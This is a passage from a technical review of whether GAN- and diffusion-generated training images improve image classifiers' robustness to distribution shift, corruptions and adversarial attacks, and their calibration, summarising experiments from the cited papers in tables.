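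The mixture's score of 8.6 points is more trustworthy. Its ordinary accuracy was close to that of the standard classifiers, so calculating the score didn't require extrapolating the line, and the score is nearly the same as the plain gain in accuracy. On ImageNet-C, the mixture gained only 1.25 points, to 21.75%.

### What the prompts contributed

Many of the 80 prompts described the kinds of image found in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The classifiers had therefore trained on styles similar to those in the tests, so their gains don't show that they would handle styles absent from their training data.

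The distances between the image sets fit this explanation. Bansal and Grover computed FID for each class and averaged the results. The generated images were closer than the photographs to ImageNet-Sketch (210 against 248) and ImageNet-R (190 against 225), the two sets with large gains. They were further than the photographs from ImageNet-V2 (223 against 179) and ObjectNet (255 against 224). Small samples inflate FID, so only the order of these scores means much.

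A more direct test changed the prompts. The next table shows percent accuracy on the 100-class subset, averaged over three architectures and three runs. Every row after the first adds 130,000 images to the 130,000 photographs.

| Added images | Ordinary | V2 | ObjectNet | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 74.8 | 42.3 | 49.8 | 28.4 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a…" | 87.4 | 75.6 | 44.9 | 59.5 | 35.7 |
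| Stable Diffusion, "a rendition of a…" | 87.4 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 67.8 | 46.3 |
| Stable Diffusion, all 80 prompts | 86.8 | 76.0 | 47.5 | 71.2 | 48.4 |
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet only | 86.7 | 75.6 | 46.1 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepAugment | 86.7 | 76.5 | 44.9 | 67.2 | 45.2 |
| PixMix | 85.3 | 73.7 | 43.9 | 56.6 | 32.7 |

Asking for "a rendition" instead of "a photo" raised accuracy on sketches from 35.7% to 46.3%, which accounted for more than half of the total gain of 20 points. The other 78 or so prompts added only two more points.

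Even the photo prompt helped, by about 7 points on sketches and 10 on renditions. Bansal and Grover take this as a sign that generated data can make a classifier robust to a style the prompt didn't request. Another explanation may be that Stable Diffusion doesn't always produce a photograph when asked for one. Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025), in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, describe this drift in style as one of two common failures when a diffusion model gets only a class name. The other is drawing the wrong object because the name has two meanings. They correct both by giving the generator a real training image along with the name. This suits their aim of accuracy on ordinary test images, but it might remove the most useful training images for a classifier that will encounter cartoons.

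In later experiments, too, accuracy rose most where the generated images resembled the test set. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion in *CNS-Bench* to produce test images of 100 ImageNet classes in eight styles and six kinds of bad weather, at several strengths. To check that the images were realistic, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on an equal mix of these images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.34% to 37.57%, while its accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 80.15% to 78.11%.

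That is a large gain on real images, but Dünkel and colleagues chose their styles mainly from ImageNet-R, including tattoos, graffiti, sculptures and plush toys, so here too the training images already covered the shift being tested. The researchers compare the fine-tuned network only with itself before fine-tuning. Comparing it with a network fine-tuned for just as long on photographs, or on altered copies of them, would show how much the generated styles contributed.

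Gains on photographs of objects in unusual places have been smaller. *ImageNet-D* (2024) describes a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ImageNet plus diffusion images that combined objects with varied surroundings and other distractions. The model scored 1.34 points higher on ObjectNet than a comparison model with different extra training data.

### Real images from the generator's own training data

If Stable Diffusion helped because its training data included sketches from the web, training the classifier directly on those sketches should help too. The retrieval control tests this by training the classifier on real images of each class retrieved from the generator's training data.

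Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, ran this control on five tasks: ImageNet, textures, aircraft models, car models and flowers. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and retrieved real ones from LAION-2B, the two billion captioned web images used to train the generator. They retrieved images by searching captions for the class name or by finding close matches in CLIP's feature space. They filtered both sets the same way, keeping the 30% of images that best fitted their labels, and fine-tuned a CLIP model on each set separately with at least three seeds.

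With equal numbers of images, the retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on every task. The gap was widest for aircraft, where the original CLIP features gave 64.9% accuracy, 139,000 generated images raised it to 68.7%, and 139,000 retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the results worse.

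The CLIP model had already been trained on LAION-2B, so neither set contained much that was new to it. Concentrating on images relevant to the task helped, and searching for such images worked better than generating them. Generated aircraft often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. Geng and colleagues also passed the retrieved photographs through Stable Diffusion to add its typical blurs and artifacts while keeping most of the content. On aircraft, even the mildest version lowered accuracy. With moderately strong artifacts, the altered photographs still gave higher accuracy than fully generated images, so both wrong content and artifacts reduced accuracy.

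Geng and colleagues describe earlier work that used the same control and trained ResNets from scratch. Retrieved images were better than generated ones when only a small part of ImageNet was available, and the two were about equal on the full dataset. On a medical task, however, a Stable Diffusion model adapted to real medical images produced better training data than a search of LAION did. This makes sense if LAION contains few suitable medical images.

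Geng and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy and left robustness to future work, so their results don't settle the question for distribution shift. An easy control would be to replace the 1.3 million generated images with real sketches, paintings and toys from LAION and test again on ImageNet-Sketch. Judging by the results on ordinary images, training on the retrieved images would probably work at least as well.

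A closed-set GAN is trained only on the classifier's own training images, so retrieving images from the GAN's training data would add nothing new. The matching control is to train the classifier for longer on those same images or on altered copies of them, as in Kua and Song's study.

GANs that redraw a photograph in another style or weather learn from images of that style or weather, so they bring in outside information and are not closed-set generators. They could still beat retrieval when someone has many photographs of fog but no labels for them, because such a GAN can add fog to labelled photographs, which keep their labels. Bansal and Grover didn't include such a GAN in their comparison.

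### Generators without outside data

The diffusion model in the 100-class table that was trained only on ImageNet is the best available guide to how training on images from a large GAN might affect robustness to natural shifts. Like BigGAN, it takes a class label, so users cannot request sketches from it.

Images from the ImageNet-only generator did not improve accuracy on sketches, which went from 28.4% to 27.9%. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, but only 19 of the 100 classes appear in ImageNet-R and 13 in ObjectNet, so a few classes could account for much of the gain. The generator was also trained on the other 900 ImageNet classes, which were not in the classifier's training data. *DiffAug* (2023), a paper on a related method, overstates the result when it cites this experiment as finding no advantage for an ImageNet-only generator.

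The extra training steps may have helped too. PixMix and DeepAugment, which alter photographs without a class-conditional generator, help test this because they added the same number of images. Averaged over the five test sets, the ImageNet-only generator scored 58.3% and PixMix 58.5%. DeepAugment, which distorts photographs by passing them through deliberately damaged image-processing networks, scored 64.1%, close to Stable Diffusion's 66.0%. It raised accuracy on sketches by almost 17 points without training on any sketches. Someone who has no outside data and worries about unfamiliar styles would do better with DeepAugment than with the ImageNet-only generator.

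A GAN would probably have done no better than the ImageNet-only diffusion model, because classifiers trained on BigGAN's images were much less accurate than those trained on images from CDM, another diffusion model limited to ImageNet. That comparison used ordinary test images, however, so it may not hold for corrupted or shifted ones.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on ImageNet also made it behave more like a closed-set generator. When a ResNeXt-50 was trained only on generated images, fine-tuning the generator raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 32.4% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy on sketches from 21.6% to 9.4%. When the generated images were added to the photographs, those from the fine-tuned generator raised accuracy on sketches by 3.2 points, compared with 15.1 for those from the original, and slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R. One epoch of fine-tuning on photographs removed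 most of the benefit. A generator can therefore match the training data more closely while its images become less useful for robustness, and a good FID to the training set doesn't show whether this has happened.

Generated images can still improve robustness through regularisation, even without outside data. The method in *DiffAug* uses no outside data. It adds noise to a training image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Classifiers trained on the results became more robust without losing accuracy on ordinary images, and the paper attributes the gain to regularisation. GAN images may not have the same effect, because a GAN starts from random numbers rather than a noisy photograph.

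### Five GANs on corrupted CIFAR-10 images

The most direct evidence on GANs comes from Oehri, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *GenFormer*. They trained DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images plus 100,000 generated images, then tested it on clean images and CIFAR-10-C. For the generators, they downloaded the best published version of each of five GANs and three diffusion-type models.

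The table shows error rates, so lower is better. Mean corruption error (mCE) summarises the errors on corrupted images. Training steps are shown as multiples of the number used in the ordinary real-only run.

| Training images | FID | Training steps | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | – | 1 | 10.5 | 23.0 |
| Real + StyleGAN-XL | 1.85 | 3 | 6.5 | 17.1 |
| Real + StyleGAN2-ADA | 2.42 | 3 | 6.4 | 15.4 |
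| Real + ReACGAN | 3.87 | 3 | 6.0 | 15.5 |
| Real + StyleGAN2 | 6.96 | 3 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| Real + BigGAN | 14.73 | 3 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| Real + EDM (diffusion) | 1.79 | 3 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Real only, 1,350 epochs | – | 4.5 | 5.5 | 14.4 |
| Real + 175,000 EDM images | 1.79 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 10.6 |

All five GANs made the classifier much better on corrupted images, without the large swings seen in the small MNIST-C series. FID was again a poor predictor of classifier performance. BigGAN had by far the worst FID of the five but produced the best classifier, while StyleGAN-XL had the best FID and produced the worst. The other two diffusion-type models did about as well as EDM.

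Training on real images alone for 1,350 epochs cut the mCE from 23.0% to 14.4%, which is lower than with any of the GANs. The clean error was slightly lower too. This run took 50% more steps than the GAN runs, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from GAN images at an equal number of steps. But it does show that the real-only classifier in the first row had not trained for long enough, and that more training on real images can achieve everything the GAN images achieved here. Oehri and colleagues ran this control to defend their own method, which uses EDM, and the results support that method. At the same number of steps, EDM images brought the mCE down to 10.6%.

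Much of the improvement on corrupted images also came from higher accuracy in general. With BigGAN images, the clean error fell by 4.9 points and the mean corruption error (mCE) by 8.2, so the gap between them narrowed from 12.5 points to 9.2. Longer training on real images narrowed it to 8.9.

The choice of classifier mattered at least as much. A ResNet-18 trained only on real images had an mCE of 15.1%, about the same as DeiT-Ti with BigGAN images. RVT-Ti, a transformer designed for robustness, reached 9.0% on real images alone, better than DeiT-Ti with images from any generator. Adding EDM images lowered RVT-Ti's mCE to 7.2%, but ResNet-18's only to 14.6%. On CIFAR-100-C, they made ResNet-18 slightly worse. Oehri and colleagues suggest that generated images teach a transformer to attend to local detail, which a convolutional network does by design. This is consistent with Kua and Song's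 study, where ResNet-18 also gained the least in ordinary test accuracy.

### New photographs and renditions with a closed-set generator

Oehri and colleagues used GANs only for the comparison on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version. Their tests on natural shifts all used EDM, a diffusion model, trained on the same images as the classifier.

On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to match CIFAR-10, adding EDM images cut DeiT-Ti's error from 22.2% to 9.8%, ConvNeXt-V2's from 11.0% to 7.9%, and ResNet-18's from 11.2% to 10.1%. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 0.7 points at these rates, so the ResNet-18 gain may be chance, but the other two are too large for that. However, the DeiT-Ti trained only on real images was undertrained, which may exaggerate its gain, and the 1,350-epoch control didn't include CIFAR-10.1.

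They also built shifted test sets for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet with 100,000 images of 64×64 pixels. Adding 100,000 EDM images reduced DeiT-Ti's error by 6.2 points on ordinary images but by only 2.7 to 2.9 points on new photographs, renditions and corrupted images. It still misclassified 89.6% of the renditions. By contrast, Bansal and Grover found that Stable Diffusion images left accuracy on ordinary images unchanged but raised accuracy on renditions by about 15 points. The classifiers and image sizes differ, but these results would be expected if images from a generator trained only on the original dataset mainly help the classifier learn that dataset's distribution, while images from a generator trained on web data add new styles.

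AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a photograph, helped more than EDM images on both renditions and corruptions. It lowered DeiT-Ti's error on renditions from 92.5% to 88.4% and its mCE from 80.6% to 72.8%, while EDM images lowered the mCE to 77.7%. Using both together lowered the error on renditions to 85.6% and the mCE to 71.0%. But when DeiT-Ti also learned from a convolutional network trained on the same photographs, adding EDM images raised its error on renditions from 83.6% to 84.8%.

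Generated images seemed especially valuable when photographs were scarce. Oehri and colleagues retrained EDM on 5,000 photographs, 5% of Tiny ImageNet, and added 100,000 of its images to those photographs. Classifiers trained on this combined set were more accurate than ones trained on 10,000 photographs alone. If both were trained for the same number of epochs, however, the classifiers given generated images took more than ten times as many training steps. The transformer gains so much from longer training that using as many steps on photographs alone could change the result considerably.

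## Adversarial training with generated images

Generated images have helped most in adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 tests above, longer training on real images helped as much as adding GAN images. In adversarial training, however, longer training on real images makes a classifier worse. Adding images from a diffusion model trained on the same data can raise its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points, but GAN images have helped less, and sometimes not at all.

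### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average loss on its training images. Adversarial training minimises its loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here θ is the classifier's weights, ℓ is the loss, and δ is the attacker's change to the image x, whose label y stays the same. The limit ε applies to each colour value separately. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness.

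Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it. The usual method calculates how the loss depends on each colour value, moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that is now more than ε from the original. After ten such steps, the method updates the network's weights using the altered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that an adversarial training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

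Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still classifies correctly under attack. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

Adversarial training needs more data because the classifier has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each image. A large network can memorise the right answers near each of 50,000 training images and still fail near new ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured how much generated images help. They trained WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet with 36 million weights, on CIFAR-10 plus different numbers of images from EDM, the diffusion model that Zheng and colleagues also used. Accuracies are in percent.

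| EDM images added | None | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at the best epoch | 54.37 | 55.71 | 58.85 | 59.91 | 62.76 | 63.35 | 64.53 |
| Robust accuracy at the last epoch | 45.29 | 48.85 | 53.42 | 59.11 | 62.77 | 63.50 | 64.51 |
| Clean accuracy at the last epoch | 82.59 | 85.47 | 87.47 | 89.48 | 90.58 | 90.89 | 91.15 |

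Without generated images, the network's robust accuracy peaked after 91 of 400 epochs and then fell by nine points. With half a million or more generated images, this decline disappeared. All these networks took the same number of training steps, so extra training can't explain the gain, although it could in many of the experiments on ordinary accuracy. Clean accuracy also rose. Adversarial training lowers it well below the 95% or so that an ordinary classifier reaches on CIFAR-10, which leaves more room for improvement.

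Altering copies of real images helps adversarial training less than adding generated images does. Most attempts to go beyond shifts and flips had failed until *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) combined other alterations with averaging the network's weights over the course of training. Wang and colleagues tried five kinds of alteration on top of a million EDM images, and none improved robust accuracy.

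### When robustness carries over to real images

A classifier might resist attacks on generated images but not on real ones. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on this difference. They define the robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an image to the nearest one that h gets wrong:

$$\text{Rob}(h,D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\right]$$

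If the real distribution D and the generated distribution G contain the classes in equal proportions, then

$$\left|\text{Rob}(h,G) - \text{Rob}(h,D)\right| \le \text{cwd}(D,G)$$

The conditional Wasserstein distance (cwd) is the average distance that the generated images of a class must be moved to match the real ones, averaged over the classes. The proof uses the fact that moving an image by some distance can bring it closer to the nearest misclassified image by at most that distance.

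The result holds for any classifier, unlike the Wasserstein bounds on ordinary error discussed earlier. A classifier can be right on every generated image and wrong on real images almost identical to them, but its mistakes then lie close to the generated images, so its robustness is low on both sets of images. Adversarial training penalises such nearby mistakes. But the theorem is about the average distance to a mistake, and doesn't directly limit the loss of accuracy under an attack of a fixed size.

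Sehwag and colleagues used a substitute for cwd called ARC, because cwd is hard to estimate from samples. They trained a network to tell real from generated images while an attacker altered both kinds of image by up to ε. Without the attacker, even a four-layer network was almost always right, whichever generator made the images. With the attacker, accuracy falls towards 50% as ε grows, and it falls at a smaller ε if the generated images are close to the real ones. ARC is the area between this accuracy curve and the 50% line, so a lower value is better.

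To test ARC, the researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, with no real images, and measured its robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images. All the generators except DDPM are GANs.

| Training images | Robust accuracy (%) | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real | 48.7 | – | – |
| DDPM | 53.1 | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
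| WGAN-ALP | 43.5 | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6 | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7 | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4 | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4 | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, while FID put StyleGAN first and ranked the two BigGAN variants far too high. This was a small test on one dataset, however, and the theory behind ARC is weaker than the result suggests. Sehwag and colleagues proved only that cwd is at least four times ARC, so a high ARC means that a generator is far from the real distribution, but a low ARC doesn't mean that it is close.

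Adding StyleGAN images to the real CIFAR-10 images lowered the robust accuracy of a larger network from 53.1% to 52.5%, while adding DDPM images raised it to 60.6%. The difference between generators was much smaller on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where a GAN called StyleFormer raised robust accuracy from 60.2% to 63.1% and DDPM raised it to 63.4%. On ImageNet, with images shrunk to 64 pixels, neither BigGAN nor DDPM raised robust accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

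Generated images also improve certified robustness, which is established by proof instead of test attacks. Training on ten million generated images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for an earlier method that used 500,000 extra real images.

### Five generators, their labels and the mixing ratio

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, compared five closed-set generators on CIFAR-10, using a million images from each to train WRN-28-10. Ten networks trained only on real images averaged 54.44% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Coverage in the table, a rough measure of variety, is the share of real test images that are the nearest test image to at least one of 10,000 generated images.

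| Generator | Type | FID | Coverage (%) | Robust accuracy, best mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | Simple statistics | 117.62 | 12.24 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | VAE | 26.44 | 33.76 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 13.78 | 39.06 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 2.57 | 48.29 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.15 | 49.10 | 60.73 |

Training on StyleGAN2 images gained 3.7 points here, whereas training on StyleGAN images lost 0.6 points in Sehwag and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Gowal and colleagues chose the best proportion of real images separately for each generator.

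BigGAN's main weakness was lack of variety. A network trained only on BigGAN images had a robust accuracy of about 95% on new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on real ones. A network trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% on real images, which was higher than a network trained on real images.

DDPM doesn't take a class as input, so its images come without labels. Gowal and colleagues labelled them with an ordinary classifier that they had trained to 95.68% accuracy on the real images. WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% when the labeller was only 74.47% accurate. Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional EDM, so the requested class served as the label. For their sets of one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

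Their "original-to-generated ratio" of 0.3 is the fraction of real images in each batch, not the ratio of real to generated images. Each epoch contained 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images, although the full generated set was 20 times as large as the real training set. Over 400 epochs, the network was trained on each real image about 120 times and each generated one about 14 times. When they used more than a million generated images, they reduced the real share to 20%.

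### Why crude images can help

Adding the Gaussian's images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, even though they are coloured blurs. The gain is small but probably real, because every mixture with 50% to 90% real images improved on real images alone.

Gowal and colleagues explain this by proving that a network of unlimited capacity can become as robust from generated images as from real ones under three conditions. The generator must have some chance of producing every kind of realistic image, the labeller must be right on all realistic images, and the generator must not produce images that happen to fool the labeller. Unrealistic images then do no harm, because the network can fit them without changing its answers on realistic ones. Each realistic image adds a region where the network's answer must hold.

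A real network has limited capacity, and fitting blurs uses some of it. To test this, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN images as the real data and trained on a mixture of 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images. Robust accuracy rose as the BigGAN images covered more of the ten classes. When they covered all ten, WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights, had robust accuracy 17 points higher than the much smaller ResNet-18.

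The blurs don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Within each class they vary in only 200 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so most realistic images have no chance of appearing. The theorem still suggests another reason why a missing mode is worse than a blurry image, since a larger classifier can fit the blurs but can't make up for a missing mode.

### Where robust accuracy stands

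An adversarially trained WRN-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images and 65.87% with extra real images. Using generated images instead, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with 100 million DDPM images, and Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with 50 million EDM images. Both generators were trained only on CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network with 300 million generated images, at seven generated images per real one, and reached 73.71%. Another of their networks reached 71.7% without training directly on any real images. In April 2026, the 73.71% network was still first on RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard. The second-ranked entry, a modified version of that network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack.

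To predict what more computing power would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of their smaller training runs:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B_q}{D^{b}} + E_q$$

L is a loss that combines clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the subscript q marks the quantities that depend on the generator's FID. E_q is a lower limit on the loss that adding images or weights cannot reduce. Its estimated value was 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a perfect generator. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect images.

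Part of the reason is that some attacks change what the image shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and the researchers judged from these answers that 727 images no longer matched their labels. If people got all the other images right, their average accuracy would also be about 90%. This was a small study by the researchers, but it suggests that 100% accuracy is the wrong target.

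The best recipes still include generated images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 and 50 million EDM images while making its internal features more like those of the diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.03%. When they used the features without generated images, on a different network, robust accuracy reached only 57.71%. Two papers from June 2026, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* and *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, also add diffusion-generated images to their training sets.

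Researchers are less sure why these images work so well. Wang and colleagues point to image quality. When they ran EDM for 5 steps instead of 20, its FID rose from 1.82 to 35.54 and robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%. Huang, Chen and Lin suspect that quality isn't the main factor, since diffusion images also tend to be easier to classify than real ones. Quality can't be the whole explanation, because even the 5-step EDM images beat real images alone by about three points.

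### Larger images and other kinds of shift

Most of these results come from 32-pixel images, and the gains on larger datasets have varied. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues added five million DDPM images and gained 0.86 points with a ResNet-152 but almost nothing with a ResNet-50. Huang, Chen and Lin gained 3.3 and 4.9 points on full-size ImageNet images with two newer networks, both pretrained on outside images.

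On Tiny ImageNet, much of the gain came from outside data. An EDM trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%.

Robustness to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Huang, Chen and Lin also tested their ImageNet networks with an attack that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each colour value. Training with generated images raised one network's accuracy under this attack from 40.0% to 43.5% but lowered the other's from 53.3% to 50.8%. Some attacks make changes larger than either limit allows. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites attacks that shift only hue and saturation and cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 below 10%.

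Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench*'s documentation that adversarial training helps on average on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C but hurts badly on fog. At the highest severity, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of foggy images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. None of the three had trained on generated images, so the test doesn't show whether such images would reduce or worsen the drop in accuracy on fog.

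The gains in robust accuracy also depend on adversarial training, since networks trained without it on synthetic images alone are vulnerable to attack. None of the experiments with generated images described here measured accuracy on new photographs, drawings or renditions, and none reported calibration. Even if they had, their confidence figures would be hard to compare with an ordinary classifier's. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained on softened labels, which set the target probability for the correct class below 100% and so change calibration whether or not the images are generated.

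## Measurements of calibration

Almost all the experiments described so far measured only accuracy. Few studies measure calibration, and few of those use GAN images, so much of this section relies on results from diffusion models, an unusual kind of GAN, and one study of patient records.

### How generated images could change confidence

Generated images could push a classifier's confidence up or down. The effects below are predictions from how training works, not findings.

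Wrong labels on synthetic images should lower a classifier's confidence. Suppose half the training set is synthetic, a tenth of the synthetic images have the wrong label, and the classifier can't tell synthetic images from real ones. Then 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the training images that clearly show a cat have some other label. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency, so the best-fitting confidence on an obvious cat is 0.95, even though every real photograph that looks like this does show a cat.

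Label smoothing is a deliberate way to produce the same effect. It discourages overconfidence by setting the target for the correct class to 1 − λ + λ/C, where C is the number of classes and λ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the other nine, the wrong labels in the example act like label smoothing with a λ of about 0.056. The effect would be weaker in a large network that memorises individual wrong labels, or in one that recognises the generator's fingerprint, because the latter could be 90% confident about synthetic cats and certain about real ones.

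Training on clean, typical images with little variety may raise a classifier's confidence. A heavily truncated GAN produces mostly easy examples, and a network can keep lowering its loss on these by making its raw scores larger. If the GAN also fails to generate ambiguous kinds of image, the training set contains a smaller share of the examples that would lower the classifier's confidence.

Extra images could also reduce overfitting. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, larger scores still lower its training loss but make it more confident on new images, including those it gets wrong. A bigger training set should limit this. *GAN-based Data Augmentation for Chest X-ray Classification* (2021) found that classifiers overfitted less with GAN images when real ones were scarce. However, the GAN had learned from a large dataset, and the reported gains are in AUROC, the chance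 that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Fill In The Gaps*, give a theoretical reason to expect more training data to improve calibration. They derive a bound on the gap between a classifier's calibration error on its training data and its expected error on new data, and the bound tightens as the training set grows. The bound assumes that all the examples come from one distribution, which may not be true when some are GAN images. In experiments on text, they found the ranges of confidence in which a classifier was badly calibrated, used the language model Llama 2 to write new examples for those ranges, and retrained the classifier. They report average reductions in ECE of up to 33% over four tasks. This method wouldn't work directly with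 an ordinary class-conditional GAN, which takes a class as its input rather than a degree of certainty.

The effect of each of these changes on calibration depends on how confident the classifier was beforehand. Lowering confidence improves calibration if the classifier was overconfident and worsens it if the classifier was underconfident. Generated images can also distort confidence if they change how common each class is, which matters most for rare classes.

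### Classifiers trained only on diffusion images

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest set of measurements. It compares four models trained on images from diffusion models, not GANs, with nine models trained on real images. SynResNet50 and SynViT-B are supervised classifiers for the ImageNet classes, trained on 1.2 million and 16 million generated images respectively. SynCLR is self-supervised and learned from 600 million generated images without class labels. SynCLIP learned to match 371 million generated images to their captions.

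Singh and colleagues computed ECE with 20 bins on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The supervised models trained on synthetic images were less well calibrated than those trained on real images, while SynCLR and SynCLIP were about as well calibrated as their real-image counterparts. On ImageNet-A, all the models were poorly calibrated, and those trained on synthetic images were generally worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that the web images used to train the generators include plenty of ordinary photographs, cartoons and sketches, but few difficult photographs like those in ImageNet-A.

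SynCLR's result depends partly on real images, which helped to set its confidence. A self-supervised model has no classes of its own, so the researchers trained a final layer on ImageNet photographs for 90 epochs to produce the probabilities.

They also tested versions of SynViT-B trained with different prompts and numbers of images. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE.

| Prompts for the generator | 1 million images | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
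|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 44 / 0.33 | 49 / 0.31 | 50 / 0.29 | 51 / 0.28 |
| 80 templates, such as "high-quality photo of…" | 45 / 0.30 | 53 / 0.24 | 54 / 0.23 | 55 / 0.23 |
| Class name with a caption | 50 / 0.25 | 58 / 0.18 | 59 / 0.17 | 60 / 0.16 |

More images and more descriptive prompts improved both accuracy and ECE. The classifiers were plausibly overconfident in every bin, though the figures don't prove it. If they were, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their ECE, which is between 0.75 and 0.80 in all twelve cases. Better training images therefore seem to have made the classifiers more accurate without much changing their average confidence.

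Differences in accuracy also affect the comparison between the synthetic and real-image models. SynResNet50 correctly classified 42.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 80.1% for the ResNet-50 trained on photographs. SynResNet50 would therefore need much lower confidence to be well calibrated. As with Bansal and Grover's robustness scores, a fairer comparison would include a real-image classifier of similar accuracy. The real-image models also came pretrained from a public library, so differences in training recipes may have affected calibration.

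### Unknown images, corruptions and attacks

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the models were less confident on images from outside the ImageNet classes, using photographs of scenes, plants and animals. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a random ImageNet photograph gets higher confidence than a random outside image, so guessing would score 0.5. ResNet-50 averaged 0.86 and SynResNet50 averaged 0.70. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 also accepted 60% of the outside images and SynResNet50 accepted 86%. Low accuracy probably explains part of this gap, since a classifier that often misclassifies ImageNet photographs will also be unsure about many of them. SynCLR scored much higher than SynResNet50, with an AUROC of 0.88, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.91 for the self-supervised models trained on real images.

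Training on synthetic images hurt performance most on corrupted and attacked images, as the percentages below show. MoCo v3 is a self-supervised model trained on real images. The attack takes 20 steps and changes each colour value by at most 1/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average over ten corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 53.0 | 16.7 |
| SynResNet50 | 42.9 | 14.4 | 1.3 |
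| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 54.3 | 9.1 |
| SynCLR | 80.5 | 49.9 | 6.2 |
| CLIP | 68.3 | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| SynCLIP | 55.1 | 23.5 | 2.0 |

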